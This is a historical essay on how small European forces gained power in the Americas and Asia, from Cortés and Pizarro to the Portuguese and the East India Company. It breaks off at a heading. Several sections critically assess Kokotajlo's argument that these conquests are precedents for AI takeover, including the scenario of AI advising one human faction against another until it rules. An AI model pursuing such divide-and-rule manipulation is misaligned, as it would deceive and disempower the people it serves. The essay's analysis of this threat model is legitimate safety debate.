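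The political scientist Jason Sharman is more sceptical. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he points out that Europeans who went overseas before about 1750 usually travelled in groups of a few hundred or a few thousand, rather than in the huge armies Parker describes. In Asia and much of Africa, they generally traded with the permission of local rulers. Europeans could dominate sea routes partly because the rulers of the great Asian empires cared far more about land. In North Africa, where European kings did send large armies, they suffered some of their worst defeats, including one in 1578 when a Moroccan army destroyed Portugal's and killed the Portuguese king.

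Sharman's point about numbers is a strong argument against the view that bigger armies won the overseas empires, but a weaker one against the view that ships and forts did, since a small crew or garrison could use them.

Sharman also doubts that rulers could learn much from war. Big wars were rare, and weather, disease, money and luck all affected the result, so a king could seldom tell which tactics had worked. He may well be right about tactics and organisation, but his argument is less convincing for weapons, because a gunsmith who made his barrels thinner could find out within weeks whether they burst, and try again.

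### How much land did Europeans take before growth sped up?

The usual figures for land under European rule come from the historian David Fieldhouse, who gave no source for them. Hoffman recalculated them for 1800 and 1914. They include Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States but leave out Antarctica.

| Year | Share of the world's land under European control |
|---|---|
| 1500 | just under 8% (Europe only) |
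| 1700 | about 20% |
| 1800 | 35% (Hoffman's recalculation: 36–51%) |
| 1914 | 84% (Hoffman's recalculation: 83–84%) |

The figure for 1700 is a rough sum of Europe's 10 million square kilometres, about 10 million of Siberia, 7 million of Spanish America and 1 or 2 million of Brazil, out of 135 million in the world. The range for 1800 is wide because Europeans claimed large parts of the Americas and Siberia that native peoples still controlled.

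Europeans' share of the world's land rose by about 76 percentage points between 1500 and 1914. Only about a sixth of that gain had come by 1700, and a little over a third by 1800 on Fieldhouse's figure. Kokotajlo (2020) argues that conquest came before faster growth, but how well these figures support that depends heavily on when world output began to accelerate. Daudin (2016), in a review of Hoffman's book, also places most of the conquest before the industrial revolution, but by area that is true only if most of the disputed claims count as control.

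The argument is stronger if the acceleration began around 1850, as Kokotajlo dates it. Fieldhouse's figure for 1878 is 67%. If the share rose steadily between 1800 and 1878, it was about 55% in 1850, and Europeans had made about 60% of their eventual gains by then.

One reply to Kokotajlo was that growth had already sped up by 1700. On the usual estimates, world population grew by 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.18% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.41% between 1700 and 1820. Britain's rate rose from 0.14% to 0.39% and then 0.76% over the same periods. So conquest and faster growth overlapped. However, the early world estimates are unreliable, and the American crops that probably caused some of the later growth spread only because Europeans had reached the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that 1700 was the first date at which an observer could have noticed the change, and that European dominance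 was already settled by then. He accepted that the history supported his argument less than he had thought.

European dominance in Asia was far from settled in 1700. The Mughal empire was close to its greatest extent, and by 1760 the Qing had added Mongolia, Tibet and Xinjiang to China. Measuring by land area also overstates Europe's early gains, because much of the land was thinly populated. In 1800 the Americas had perhaps 25 million people, compared with roughly 340 million in China.

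But Kokotajlo is right that military power can grow without showing up in output. French military spending in 1752, a year of peace, was between 3% and 7% of GDP. If productivity in the military sector grew 0.6% a year, that added only 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points to the whole economy's annual growth. Even this gain probably disappeared, since Hoffman thinks the damage wars did to trade and capital more than cancelled it out.

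### How large was the gap?

The archaeologist Ian Morris estimated the gap in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). He scored the most developed parts of the West and of East Asia on energy use, the size of the largest city, information technology and war-making capacity. The region that led in a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and earlier scores are fractions of that. For war-making, Morris compared the size of forces, the range and destructiveness of their weapons, and their ability to move and supply themselves. The two regions are nearly level around 1500. In 1800 the West scores about 0.5 and the East 0.12, in 1900 the West scores 5 and the East 1, and in 2000 the West scores 250 and the East 12.5.

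These scores are largely judgement, as Morris acknowledges. No single unit measures both a Ming army and an aircraft carrier, so he had to decide what ratio between them seemed reasonable. The early scores are also so small that rounding matters. If the East's score for 1800 were 0.05 higher or lower, the West's lead would be 3 to 1 or 7 to 1 instead of about 4 to 1.

Hoffman's firing rates also give European infantry a lead of about 4 to 1. He assumes that a matchlock fired 0.5 successful shots a minute, while a French flintlock fired 0.67 in 1700 and 2 in 1750. Qing armies still carried matchlocks in 1839. If these performed like the French ones of 1600, French guns fired a third faster than Qing guns in 1700 and four times as fast by 1750. That is a growth gap of 2.2 percentage points a year, nearly three times the gap between Britain and China in growth in income per head in the same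 century.

Europe had a fourfold lead in firepower only over places that did not copy it. Indian rulers bought European guns and hired European officers, so they stayed much closer. They had also long relied on fast cavalry, against which slow guns did little. Hoffman dates the large effect of European methods in India to the late eighteenth century, when lighter field guns arrived. Europe's advantage on land over the Ottomans became clear somewhat earlier, and the Ottomans had lost most of Hungary by 1699. Europe and China probably had no large gap on land before the middle of the eighteenth century, and they did not fight a war that could test this until 1839.

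Europeans led at sea in the Indian Ocean from soon after 1500, but not off the coast of China, where Ming fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521–22 and the Dutch in 1633. According to Hoffman, Andrade's work suggests that European warships were probably better than Chinese war junks by 1700, but that European infantry drill was no better than China's.

The gap was widest in the Americas, where it existed from first contact. In 1519 the peoples of Mexico and Peru, long isolated from the Old World, had no horses, iron weapons or guns.

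## How did a few hundred Spaniards bring down the Aztec and Inca empires?

Between 1519 and 1533, two private expeditions overthrew the largest states in the Americas. The Spanish crown sent no army with either, and the first commander did not have permission to conquer.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

The Aztec empire was a league of cities led by the Mexica people of Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 on the site of modern Mexico City. It collected tribute from several million people, many of whom resented it.

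Hernán Cortés landed near modern Veracruz in April 1519. Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* gives him 508 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses, while Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* gives him 450 men and 10 cannon. His licence allowed him only to explore the coast and bring captives back to Cuba. He won over the Totonacs, who lived near the coast, and marched inland in August. Tlaxcala, an independent state and old enemy of the Aztecs, fought several pitched battles against him and then became his ally. In November he reached Tenochtitlan with a few hundred Spaniards and about 6,000 native warriors. The emperor, Moctezuma II, let them in. Cortés soon took him prisoner and began to rule through him.

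In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's own. Cortés hurried to the coast, beat Narváez in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, whom Cortés had left in charge of the capital, massacred the celebrants at a religious festival, and the city rebelled. Cortés got back into the city, but Moctezuma died during the fighting (Spanish and native accounts disagree about who killed him). On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled along a causeway and lost most of their men. They defeated a large Aztec army at Otumba two weeks later and took shelter in Tlaxcala.

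Narváez's ships had also brought smallpox, which reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. It killed Cuitlahuac, the new ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after a reign of only eighty days. Cortés spent the following months defeating or winning over the cities around the lake. In May 1521 he besieged the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 small warships and at least 75,000 native allies. The city fell on 13 August.

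### Peru, 1532–1572

The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one and almost as young. According to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025), the empire was about a century old when Francisco Pizarro first reached its territory in 1528, and it had conquered most of its land in the previous sixty years. Around that time an epidemic, possibly smallpox spreading ahead of the Spaniards, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir. Two of his other sons, Atahualpa and Huascar, then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa won in 1532.

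Pizarro landed again that May and marched to the highland town of Cajamarca with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Atahualpa was camped nearby with an army of about 40,000 men, according to Macmillan, or 80,000, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *First Encounters*. Macmillan says Atahualpa intended to seize the Spaniards' horses and ablest men and execute the rest. On 16 November he entered the town square with several thousand attendants, few of them armed. Spaniards hiding in the surrounding buildings charged out, killed a great many of them and captured him. The army outside the town did not counter-attack.

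Atahualpa gave orders from captivity for eight months while his subjects collected a ransom. John Hemming's history *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970) puts the ransom at roughly six tonnes of gold and twelve of silver. Pizarro had him executed anyway in July 1533. In November he took the capital, Cusco, with the help of Huascar's supporters, and installed Manco Inca, another son of Huayna Capac, as a puppet emperor.

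Manco escaped in 1536 and raised a huge army. In Hemming's account, about 190 Spaniards held Cusco against him, only about 80 of them with horses. Manco's generals wiped out four columns of reinforcements and attacked Lima, Pizarro's new capital on the coast. But both cities held out, Manco's army drifted home, and in 1537 he retreated to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba. His successors ruled a small independent state there until 1572, when the Spaniards captured and beheaded his son Túpac Amaru.

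### Steel, horses and ships

Guns did much less than people tend to assume. The historian Matthew Restall points out that cannon were few and hard to move without roads, and that powder got too wet to fire in the humid lowlands (*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, 2012). Most Spaniards with a handgun were lucky to fire one shot before using it as a club. Pizarro had only about a dozen handguns, according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*.

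Restall thinks the steel sword was the only weapon that was clearly valuable. It was longer and less brittle than the obsidian-edged weapons of Mexico, and longer and sharper than Andean clubs and copper-tipped axes. Those clubs could batter a man in a steel helmet but rarely killed him. The military historian John Guilmartin, whom Restall quotes, thought the other Spanish advantages took effect only because of the steel hand weapons.

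Daniel gives more weight to formations. An Aztec warrior needed room to swing his club, and the anthropologist Ross Hassig estimates that men in the front line stood about six feet apart. Spanish infantry fought shoulder to shoulder, so each Aztec in front might face two swordsmen at once. While the infantry pinned the Aztecs down, horsemen charged through their ranks. At Otumba they charged repeatedly in groups of five, aiming for the commanders. European infantry had learned to stop cavalry by standing close together with long pikes, but peoples who had never seen a horse had no reason to develop the tactic. The Aztecs did improvise pikes, and at Xochimilco in 1521 they halted a charge and pulled Cortés off his horse. But retraining an army takes years, and a dense formation would also have been an easy target for cannon.

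Another common explanation is that the Aztecs lost because they tried to capture enemies for sacrifice instead of killing them. Martin argues in *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire* that rituals required few victims, that an army could easily capture them during normal fighting, and that the need for them did not shape how the Mexica fought.

Steel and horses were much less useful away from open ground. The Spaniards could not form up or charge on the causeways out of Tenochtitlan, and they nearly lost the war there in one night. When they came back, they had a shipbuilder construct brigantines, small sailing warships with cannon, from timbers that thousands of Tlaxcalan porters carried over the mountains. The ships controlled the lake around the city and helped to cut off its supplies.

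### How much did smallpox matter?

Historians agree that smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 but have disagreed about its severity. Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild, much like those in Europe at the time, and that a Franciscan friar known as Motolinía had invented the catastrophe to match the plagues of Egypt. McCaa (1995) replied in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*. He checked a much wider range of Spanish and native records and found several that did not depend on the friar, including a report that a Spanish judge wrote in August 1520 after sailing with Narváez. One of Cortés's soldiers later testified that the disease had killed more than a quarter of the people. Motolinía wrote that half had died in some provinces and rather fewer in others, but whoever abridged his manuscript changed this to more than half in most provinces. McCaa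 concludes that the death rate was well above Europe's but below half.

In Spain nearly everyone caught smallpox as a child, so most adults were immune, but nobody in Mexico was. If children were a third of the population, an epidemic that infected all ages would kill about three times as large a share of the people as one that infected only children, even if each patient faced the same risk of dying. The risk was also higher in Mexico, because whole families fell ill together and nobody was left to fetch water or make food. McCaa compares this with an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted nursing, 24 died, whereas a settlement about half as large that refused it lost 163.

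Smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had persuaded his people to stand by the Spaniards after they fled Tenochtitlan. If it killed a third of the warriors on each side, the ratio between the two native coalitions would have stayed the same, but it also disrupted government. Cuitlahuac had been rallying other states against the Spaniards when he died, and his young successor had no time to secure their allegiance. Elsewhere, lords asked Cortés to choose replacements for rulers who had died, which gave him a say in the politics of cities he had never conquered. Bernal Díaz, who fought under Cortés, recalled that the Spaniards entered the city of Texcoco unopposed in early 1521 partly because many of its warriors were still too weak to fight.

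In Peru the epidemic came before the fighting. It probably mattered most because it killed the emperor and his heir, which caused the civil war.

### Allies, hostages and reinforcements

The conquerors had different advantages at each critical moment:

| Place and date | Spaniards | Native allies | Had an epidemic struck? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, November 1519 | A few hundred | About 6,000 | No | Cortés seizes Moctezuma |
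| Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | Over 1,000 | Several thousand | No | Spaniards flee with heavy losses |
| Tenochtitlan, May–August 1521 | About 1,000 | 75,000 to 200,000 | Yes | City falls |
| Cajamarca, November 1532 | 168 | Hardly any | Yes | Pizarro seizes Atahualpa |
| Cusco, 1536–37 | About 190 | Some, number uncertain | Yes | City holds out |

Cortés lost Tenochtitlan in June 1520 even though he had more Spaniards than in 1519, along with steel, horses and, at first, a captive emperor. By 1521 he had gained ships and a vast native army, and smallpox had weakened the defenders. Because these changes happened together, we cannot tell from the history how he would have done with only one of them.

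The allies seem indispensable, though. Spaniards made up at most about one in 75 of the besiegers, so the siege was largely a war between two native coalitions. Restall argues that Spanish steel allowed the invaders to survive until allies could rescue them. Events in Tlaxcala support him, since the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés only after failing to destroy him in several battles. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, people identified with their own city or community and felt no loyalty to the empire that taxed them. The Mexica probably seemed a greater danger to the Tlaxcalans than a few hundred strangers did.

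Capturing the ruler worked far better in Peru than in Mexico. After Moctezuma's death the Mexica chose a new emperor, who expelled the Spaniards. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against Huascar, and while the Spaniards held Atahualpa prisoner, he had Huascar killed. When Pizarro then executed Atahualpa, neither claimant was left. Atahualpa's generals had also obeyed his orders not to attack during his captivity, which gave Pizarro time to bring in more men.

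Kokotajlo says the conquests were more or less complete without support from home. That is correct if "home" means Spain, but the Spaniards had colonies within a few weeks' sail. Cortés had 580 men in Tlaxcala in 1520, forty of them horsemen, and about 1,000 by the following May, although most of the veterans of his own landing were probably dead by then. Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro brought about 150 men to Cajamarca in 1533, nearly doubling the force, and his return from Chile in 1537 ended Manco's hopes of retaking Cusco. The Aztecs and Incas could recruit more warriors, but they had no outside source of horses or steel.

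### Kokotajlo's argument

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is the most discussed use of this history in the debate about AI. Afonso is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period. Kokotajlo was responding to a view he attributed to Paul Christiano and others, that nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined.

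Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors had a tiny fraction of their victims' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and were often fighting one another. Their technology was better, but their enemies could still kill an armoured man and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. AI systems with a similar advantage over people might therefore take over without any miraculous technology, perhaps by advising one human faction against another and gradually becoming its real rulers.

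Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease had destroyed American societies and that strategy and technology had relatively little to do with it. As evidence, he noted that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease cut the victims' strength by 90%, a force outmatched 10,000 to 1 would still be outmatched 1,000 to 1. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people is not just smaller, because its chain of command also collapses.

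Neither side's figure fits the period of the conquests. Losses of around 90% in Mexico built up over a century, and the first epidemic killed well under half. Kokotajlo made this point himself. But Barnett was right that counting soldiers misses the damage from disease, as the deaths of the rulers Cuitlahuac and Huayna Capac show. The 1,000-to-1 ratio, which compares an empire of millions with Cortés's 1,000 men, also leaves out the conquerors' allies. Cortés had at least 75,000 allied warriors beside him by the time he won.

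In a follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to find and checked it against William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of both conquests. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%, because he controlled Mexico through Moctezuma before it arrived. He ranked horses as the most important technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and thought the brigantines might have been necessary. He also found that Pizarro had consulted Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Commenters complained that his predictions were vague and that Prescott was badly out of date. After reading more histories, he withdrew a caveat he had added to the original post, that such takeovers happen at least in times of chaos and disruption.

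The withdrawal seems a mistake for Mexico and Peru. Cortés's control before the epidemic lasted about seven months and ended in a rout, and Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war. Kokotajlo's better defence is that civil wars and discontented provinces are common enough for an invader to find some.

Another commenter quoted the military historian Bret Devereaux, who thinks American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in technology. In his view, a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army would have had many of the same advantages as the Spaniards if it could have crossed the ocean, because the decisive technologies (metal weapons, horses and dense, disciplined infantry) were ancient. Kokotajlo saw no strong conflict with his own view, since he had also named technology as a cause. But Devereaux's argument undermines Kokotajlo's description of the advantage as modest.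 A gap of thousands of years can look modest in a list of inventions and still be overwhelming in battle, because an army that has never met cavalry has no effective defense against it. Mexico and Peru are therefore poor evidence about what someone with a small technological lead can do.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considered whether he had picked only the successes, and answered that the Spaniards had not had many failures alongside a few victories. Restall says the opposite, that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Here are some of the better-known attempts, including Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada's conquest of the Muisca, who lived in the highlands of modern Colombia:

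| Expedition | Spaniards at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | The Maya killed about half; he died of his wounds |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 600 | Conquest |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 400 | Four survivors eventually reached Mexico City |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 | About 400 | Withdrew |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532–33 | 168 at Cajamarca | Conquest |
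| Jiménez de Quesada, Colombia, 1536–38 | 600 or more | Conquest, though most of his men died on the way |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | About 600 | De Soto and about half his men died |
| Gonzalo Pizarro and Orellana, Amazonia, 1541–42 | About 220 | Most died; no conquest |

Three of these eight succeeded. The list is far from complete, so this fraction is not a reliable estimate of the odds, but the failures show that better weapons and experience were not enough. Hernando de Soto had commanded horsemen at Cajamarca, and he led several times as many men into North America as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He tried the same tactic of taking rulers hostage, but each chief controlled only a small territory, so de Soto had to begin again whenever he entered the next one. Narváez led hundreds of men into Florida, where disease, hunger, shipwreck and attacks destroyed his expedition.

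All three conquests were of peoples with powerful rulers, while most of the failures were against people who had no single government to seize. Macmillan similarly describes the Aztec and Inca empires as more vulnerable to a complete takeover than the fragmented Maya of Yucatán, whose last independent kingdom survived until the end of the seventeenth century. A conqueror of Cusco inherited roads, storehouses and officials who already collected tribute, but Florida had nothing comparable.

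Long wars on the edges of the conquered empires fit the same pattern. In Chile the Mapuche, farmers without a central state, learned to use horses and long pikes within a few years. Lautaro, who had worked as a groom for the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia, led the force that killed Valdivia in 1553. By 1604 the Mapuche had destroyed the seven Spanish towns south of the Biobío river, and they remained independent until the Chilean army occupied their land between 1861 and 1883. In northern Mexico, nomads whom the Spaniards called Chichimecas attacked the road to the silver mines from about 1550. After about forty years of war, the Spaniards secured peace mostly through gifts of food and cloth.

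Spain could also keep trying after failures, and Pizarro's conquest followed two unsuccessful voyages. If each expedition against an empire had only a 25% chance of success, five independent attempts would have had a 76% chance of producing at least one conquest. These cases therefore support Kokotajlo's claim that a small group can occasionally take over a much larger society, but they are not grounds for expecting a given small group to succeed unless it can retry after failing or its target is a centralised state in crisis.

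### From the fall of the rulers to control of the land

Cortés took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, 28 months after landing in Mexico, and Pizarro entered the Inca capital, Cusco, about 18 months after landing in Peru. The two conquests gave Castile, a kingdom of perhaps 5 million people, a claim to rule something like 15 million. The small growth gaps of the time would have taken centuries to produce a gain that large.

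The Spaniards claimed to rule 15 million people but were far from controlling them. One of Kokotajlo's commenters denied that they had conquered Mexico and Peru at all, arguing that they had toppled two young and unpopular empires and that most people remained outside Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the victims lose any realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences come a century later.

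His test is a good one, but it gives a later date for Peru than he might like. Manco came close to retaking Cusco in 1536, so the Incas still had a chance at least three years after the capital fell. The Spaniards then fought one another intermittently until 1554. In Mexico the chance probably ended in 1521, when the only army able to expel the Spaniards was the one that had just helped them win. Later epidemics made a reversal even harder. McCaa's outline *Smallpox and catastrophe* ranks the epidemics of 1545–46 and 1577–79 as more severe than the one of 1520.

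Those epidemics also reduced what Spain gained from the conquests. If the population under Spanish rule fell by 90%, from 15 million to 1.5 million, it went from three times Castile's to less than a third of it. Silver made the conquests so valuable to the Spanish crown, but the great mines at Potosí, in modern Bolivia, and Zacatecas, in Mexico, did not open until 1545 and 1546.

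## How did Portugal and the English East India Company gain power in Asia?

Epidemics did not help Europeans in Asia, where people had lived with smallpox for at least as long as Europeans had. Asian armies also had horses, steel and gunpowder. India's income per head was lower than Britain's by 1600, but its total output was many times larger. Even so, Portugal dominated the western Indian Ocean within about a decade of arriving. The English East India Company, a private trading company with its own army, became the strongest power in India between 1757 and 1818.

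### Portugal's guns and ships

Vasco da Gama reached Calicut, on India's south-western coast, in 1498 with three ships. Portugal had between 1 and 1.5 million people, and its kings sent about 150 ships to Asia between 1501 and 1510. At any time, most of these were carrying pepper home, under repair or sunk, so the Portuguese in Asia could use only a fraction of them, and they had only a few thousand men. Bijapur, one of several sultanates in southern India, fielded more than 40,000 men against them in 1510.

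At sea these numbers mattered much less. The large inland states lived on land taxes and kept few warships, and merchants generally sailed unarmed. Portuguese ships carried heavy guns that could sink a vessel from a distance. Shipwrights in much of the western Indian Ocean sewed hulls together with coconut fibre, and these hulls could not easily carry heavy guns or withstand their fire. Off Calicut in 1503, da Gama's ships kept their distance from a much larger fleet and wrecked it with gunfire before its crews could board them.

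The strongest response came from the Mamluk sultanate, which ruled Egypt and Syria. Spices travelled through its territory to Venice, and according to the magazine AramcoWorld, taxes on the trade provided a significant part of its revenue. The sultan imported timber, which Egypt lacked, and built a fleet that beat a Portuguese squadron in 1508. In February 1509 the Portuguese viceroy, Francisco de Almeida, attacked the Mamluk fleet at Diu, a port in Gujarat, with 18 ships and about 1,500 Portuguese soldiers. The Mamluks and their Indian allies had more than 100 vessels, but only about a dozen were large warships. The Mamluk commander kept these anchored near the shore, and the governor of Diu, who had been corresponding with the Portuguese, gave him little help. Almeida destroyed or captured nearly all of the large warships. The Portuguese faced no comparable fleet again until the Ottomans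 sent one in 1538.

### Ports and passes

Afonso de Albuquerque, who replaced Almeida later in 1509, wanted ports that controlled the routes in and out of the Indian Ocean. Malacca controlled the strait that led to China and the spice islands, Hormuz the mouth of the Persian Gulf, and Aden the approach to the Red Sea. Goa, on India's west coast, would be his base.

| Port and date | Attackers | Defenders | Result |
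|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 1507 | 460 men, 6 ships | Reportedly 30,000 men, 400 ships | Ruler agreed to pay tribute, but the Portuguese soon left |
| Goa, early 1510 | 1,600 Portuguese, over 2,000 Indian allies | Over 40,000 men in the counter-attack | Captured, then lost |
| Goa, November 1510 | 1,680 Portuguese, 34 ships | 8,000 to 10,000 men | Captured |
| Malacca, 1511 | About 1,200 men | Reportedly 20,000 men | Captured |
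| Aden, March 1513 | 1,700 Portuguese, 800 Indians | Unknown | Repulsed |
| Hormuz, 1515 | About 1,500 Portuguese, 700 Indians | Little resistance | Captured |

The figures for defenders come mainly from the Portuguese, who had good reason to exaggerate them. Local help and good timing also mattered. Timoji, a Hindu corsair, had suggested attacking Goa and brought 2,000 men. The sultan of Bijapur died between the two attacks, leaving the throne to a boy. At Malacca, Chinese merchants with grievances against the sultan lent the Portuguese boats.

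From these bases the Portuguese taxed other people's trade. They required Asian merchant ships to carry a *cartaz*, a written pass, and could seize any ship that sailed without one. The pass was cheap, but it obliged the ship to call at a Portuguese port and pay customs duties, often around 5% of the cargo's value. By the late sixteenth century customs duties supplied more than half the revenue of the government at Goa. In Lisbon, the spice trade brought in more than a third of the crown's revenue by the late 1510s, before subtracting the cost of the fleets.

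### Did Albuquerque complete his plan?

According to Kokotajlo, the Portuguese plan was to "conquer strategic ports around the region so that no one else can trade there". He writes that Albuquerque had completed it by 1513, but Albuquerque did not secure Hormuz until 1515 and never took Aden. When his men tried to climb Aden's walls in March 1513, their ladders broke under the weight, and he gave up after losing between 100 and 200 men. He then sailed into the Red Sea but accomplished little there. According to *All the wealth of the world will be in your hands*, a study of the geographical reports that followed the expedition, its purpose was to gather information for blocking the entrance to that sea, so the blockade was still only a plan in 1513.

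The Portuguese disrupted the Red Sea trade for some decades, but they lacked the ships to stop it. Their officials also had an interest in letting trade through, because it brought in duties at Hormuz. The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517 and took Aden in 1538. The sultanate of Aceh, in Sumatra, began sending pepper directly across the ocean to the Red Sea. In 1940 the historian Frederic Lane showed that by the 1560s Venetian merchants were buying at least as much pepper in Alexandria as they had before da Gama's voyage.

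One of Kokotajlo's critics objected that Albuquerque had conquered trading ports, which is less remarkable than conquering civilisations. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than its attackers, and that army sizes had again been a poor guide to who would win. He is right about this, and also that neither plague nor an overwhelming technical lead explains Albuquerque's success, since some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. But a naval power can hold a port much more easily than an inland city, because ships can bring in food and reinforcements. Bijapur besieged Goa again in 1570, reportedly with 100,000 men against an initial garrison of 3,650, and withdrew after nearly a year. Ships could not help the Portuguese conquer Bijapur itself, and they did not try.

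Portugal's advantage shrank further east. A Portuguese embassy reached Canton in 1517, but officials there soon heard complaints that Portuguese captains had built a fort and bought kidnapped children. In 1521 a Ming fleet of about fifty ships blockaded a handful of Portuguese vessels near the mouth of the Pearl River, three of which escaped in a storm. Another small squadron arrived the next year and lost two ships. The Ming copied the breech-loading guns they captured, and for the next thirty years the Portuguese traded in China mostly as smugglers. They settled at Macau in 1557 with the permission of local officials, to whom they later paid rent.

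### From Plassey to the revenues of Bengal

The East India Company, founded in 1600, traded in India for a century and a half before ruling much of it. In 1686 it attacked the Mughal empire, which dominated most of the subcontinent. Company ships seized Indian merchant vessels, but Mughal troops overran most of Bombay, and in 1690 the Company had to pay a fine of 150,000 rupees and ask the emperor's pardon. The empire began to break up after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. Provincial governors, known as nawabs, became rulers in their own right, and the Marathas, a group of military powers from western India, demanded protection money from their richer neighbours.

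In June 1757 the Company's commander in Bengal, Robert Clive, fought the nawab, Siraj-ud-Daulah, at Plassey, with about 3,000 men, some two thirds of them Indian, against about 50,000. Most of the nawab's army did not fight. The Company had plotted with Mir Jafar, one of his commanders, and with the Jagat Seths, the leading bankers of Bengal, who wanted a new ruler. The Company offered Mir Jafar the throne, and in return he promised enormous sums to the Company and to its officers personally. Clive alone received £234,000. Most of the money therefore went to the British, not to the Indian commanders, whom Clive is often said to have bribed. The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Roy (2010) repeats the phrase in *Rethinking the Origins of British India* and adds that such deals were not peculiarly European, since ancient Indian manuals of statecraft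 recommended them.

At Buxar, in October 1764, about 7,000 Company troops, all but around 900 of them Indian, beat at least 40,000 men under the deposed nawab of Bengal, the nawab of Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The nawab of Awadh had hired European commanders at 300 to 1,000 rupees a month each, when an ordinary foot soldier earned less than ten. The Company lost more than 800 killed and wounded, compared with about 70 at Plassey.

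In 1765 the defeated emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa. Nogues-Marco (2021), in *Measuring Colonial Extraction*, estimates that the Company controlled 378,000 square kilometres that year, with 30 million people. That was between three and four times the population of Great Britain.

### How fast did the Company's revenue grow?

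Roy estimates the revenue of the Company's territories at £3 million around the time of the grant, £8 million in 1800 and £13 million in 1818, average growth of 2.7% a year. Official accounts printed in the Journal of the House of Lords' *Affairs of the East India Company* give a higher figure for 1817–18, £18.4 million, which would raise the growth rate to 3.4%. Roy's source may have subtracted some collection costs. By either figure, the Company's revenue grew about 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year faster than the British economy had in the eighteenth century.

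These rates leave out the largest jump, because Roy's £3 million already includes £2.6 million from Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Before Plassey, the Company probably collected less than £300,000 a year from land and customs in India. Even at that figure, its revenue grew tenfold in eight years, or about 33% a year, while Bengal produced no more than before.

The Company's position relative to its main rivals changed faster than its own revenue did. The Peshwa, based at Poona, was the nominal head of the Marathas:

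| Date | Company (£ million) | Peshwa (£ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1764–65 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1800 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1818 | 13 | 1.6 | 8 |

The Company's revenue grew faster than the Peshwa's by 2.8 percentage points a year up to 1800 and by 7.8 points after it. Changes in the value of money cannot explain this gap, because they affected both sides. About two thirds of the widening after 1800 came from the fall in the Peshwa's income. The table exaggerates the Company's lead over the Marathas as a whole, since other Maratha rulers had their own revenues. Some estimates put the combined revenue of all the Maratha rulers at £12 million in 1792 and £16 million in 1800, but Roy considers these hugely inflated.

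### How conquest paid for conquest

Roy found that the Company's income could not cover its campaigns, so it borrowed heavily. It raised 90% of its war loans in India, where interest rates were about double the 5% it would have paid in England. Its debt rose from 120% of a year's revenue in 1793 to over 300% in 1809. Lenders accepted this because they could see that taxes would service the debt. Nogues-Marco explains that Parliament's charters of 1793 and 1813 also required the Company to spend its Indian revenue, after the costs of collection, first on the army and navy and second on interest to creditors in India.

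According to a review in the Indian magazine Open, a later book by Roy describes how businesses in Benares, a centre of banking and trade, supplied the Company's campaigns with goods and finance. Roy is wary, however, of giving Indian bankers too much credit for the Company's success, because its rivals depended on bankers just as heavily. He thinks bankers backed whichever state looked solvent.

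Each war then brought the Company more taxpayers. In the official accounts for 1817–18, about £7.4 million of the £18.4 million came from land the Company had acquired since 1792, in Mysore, the Carnatic, Tanjore, Hyderabad, Awadh and the Maratha north. Subsidies from dependent rulers added another £0.4 million. Some of the growth came from heavier taxes. In the provinces taken from Awadh and the Marathas, land revenue rose by more than half between 1803–04 and 1817–18, according to Nogues-Marco. In Bengal, a severe famine in 1770 wiped out some of the Company's early revenue gains.

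Even in 1817–18, the year it finally defeated the Marathas, the Company had less than £0.6 million left after charges and interest.

### Why did Mysore and the Marathas lose?

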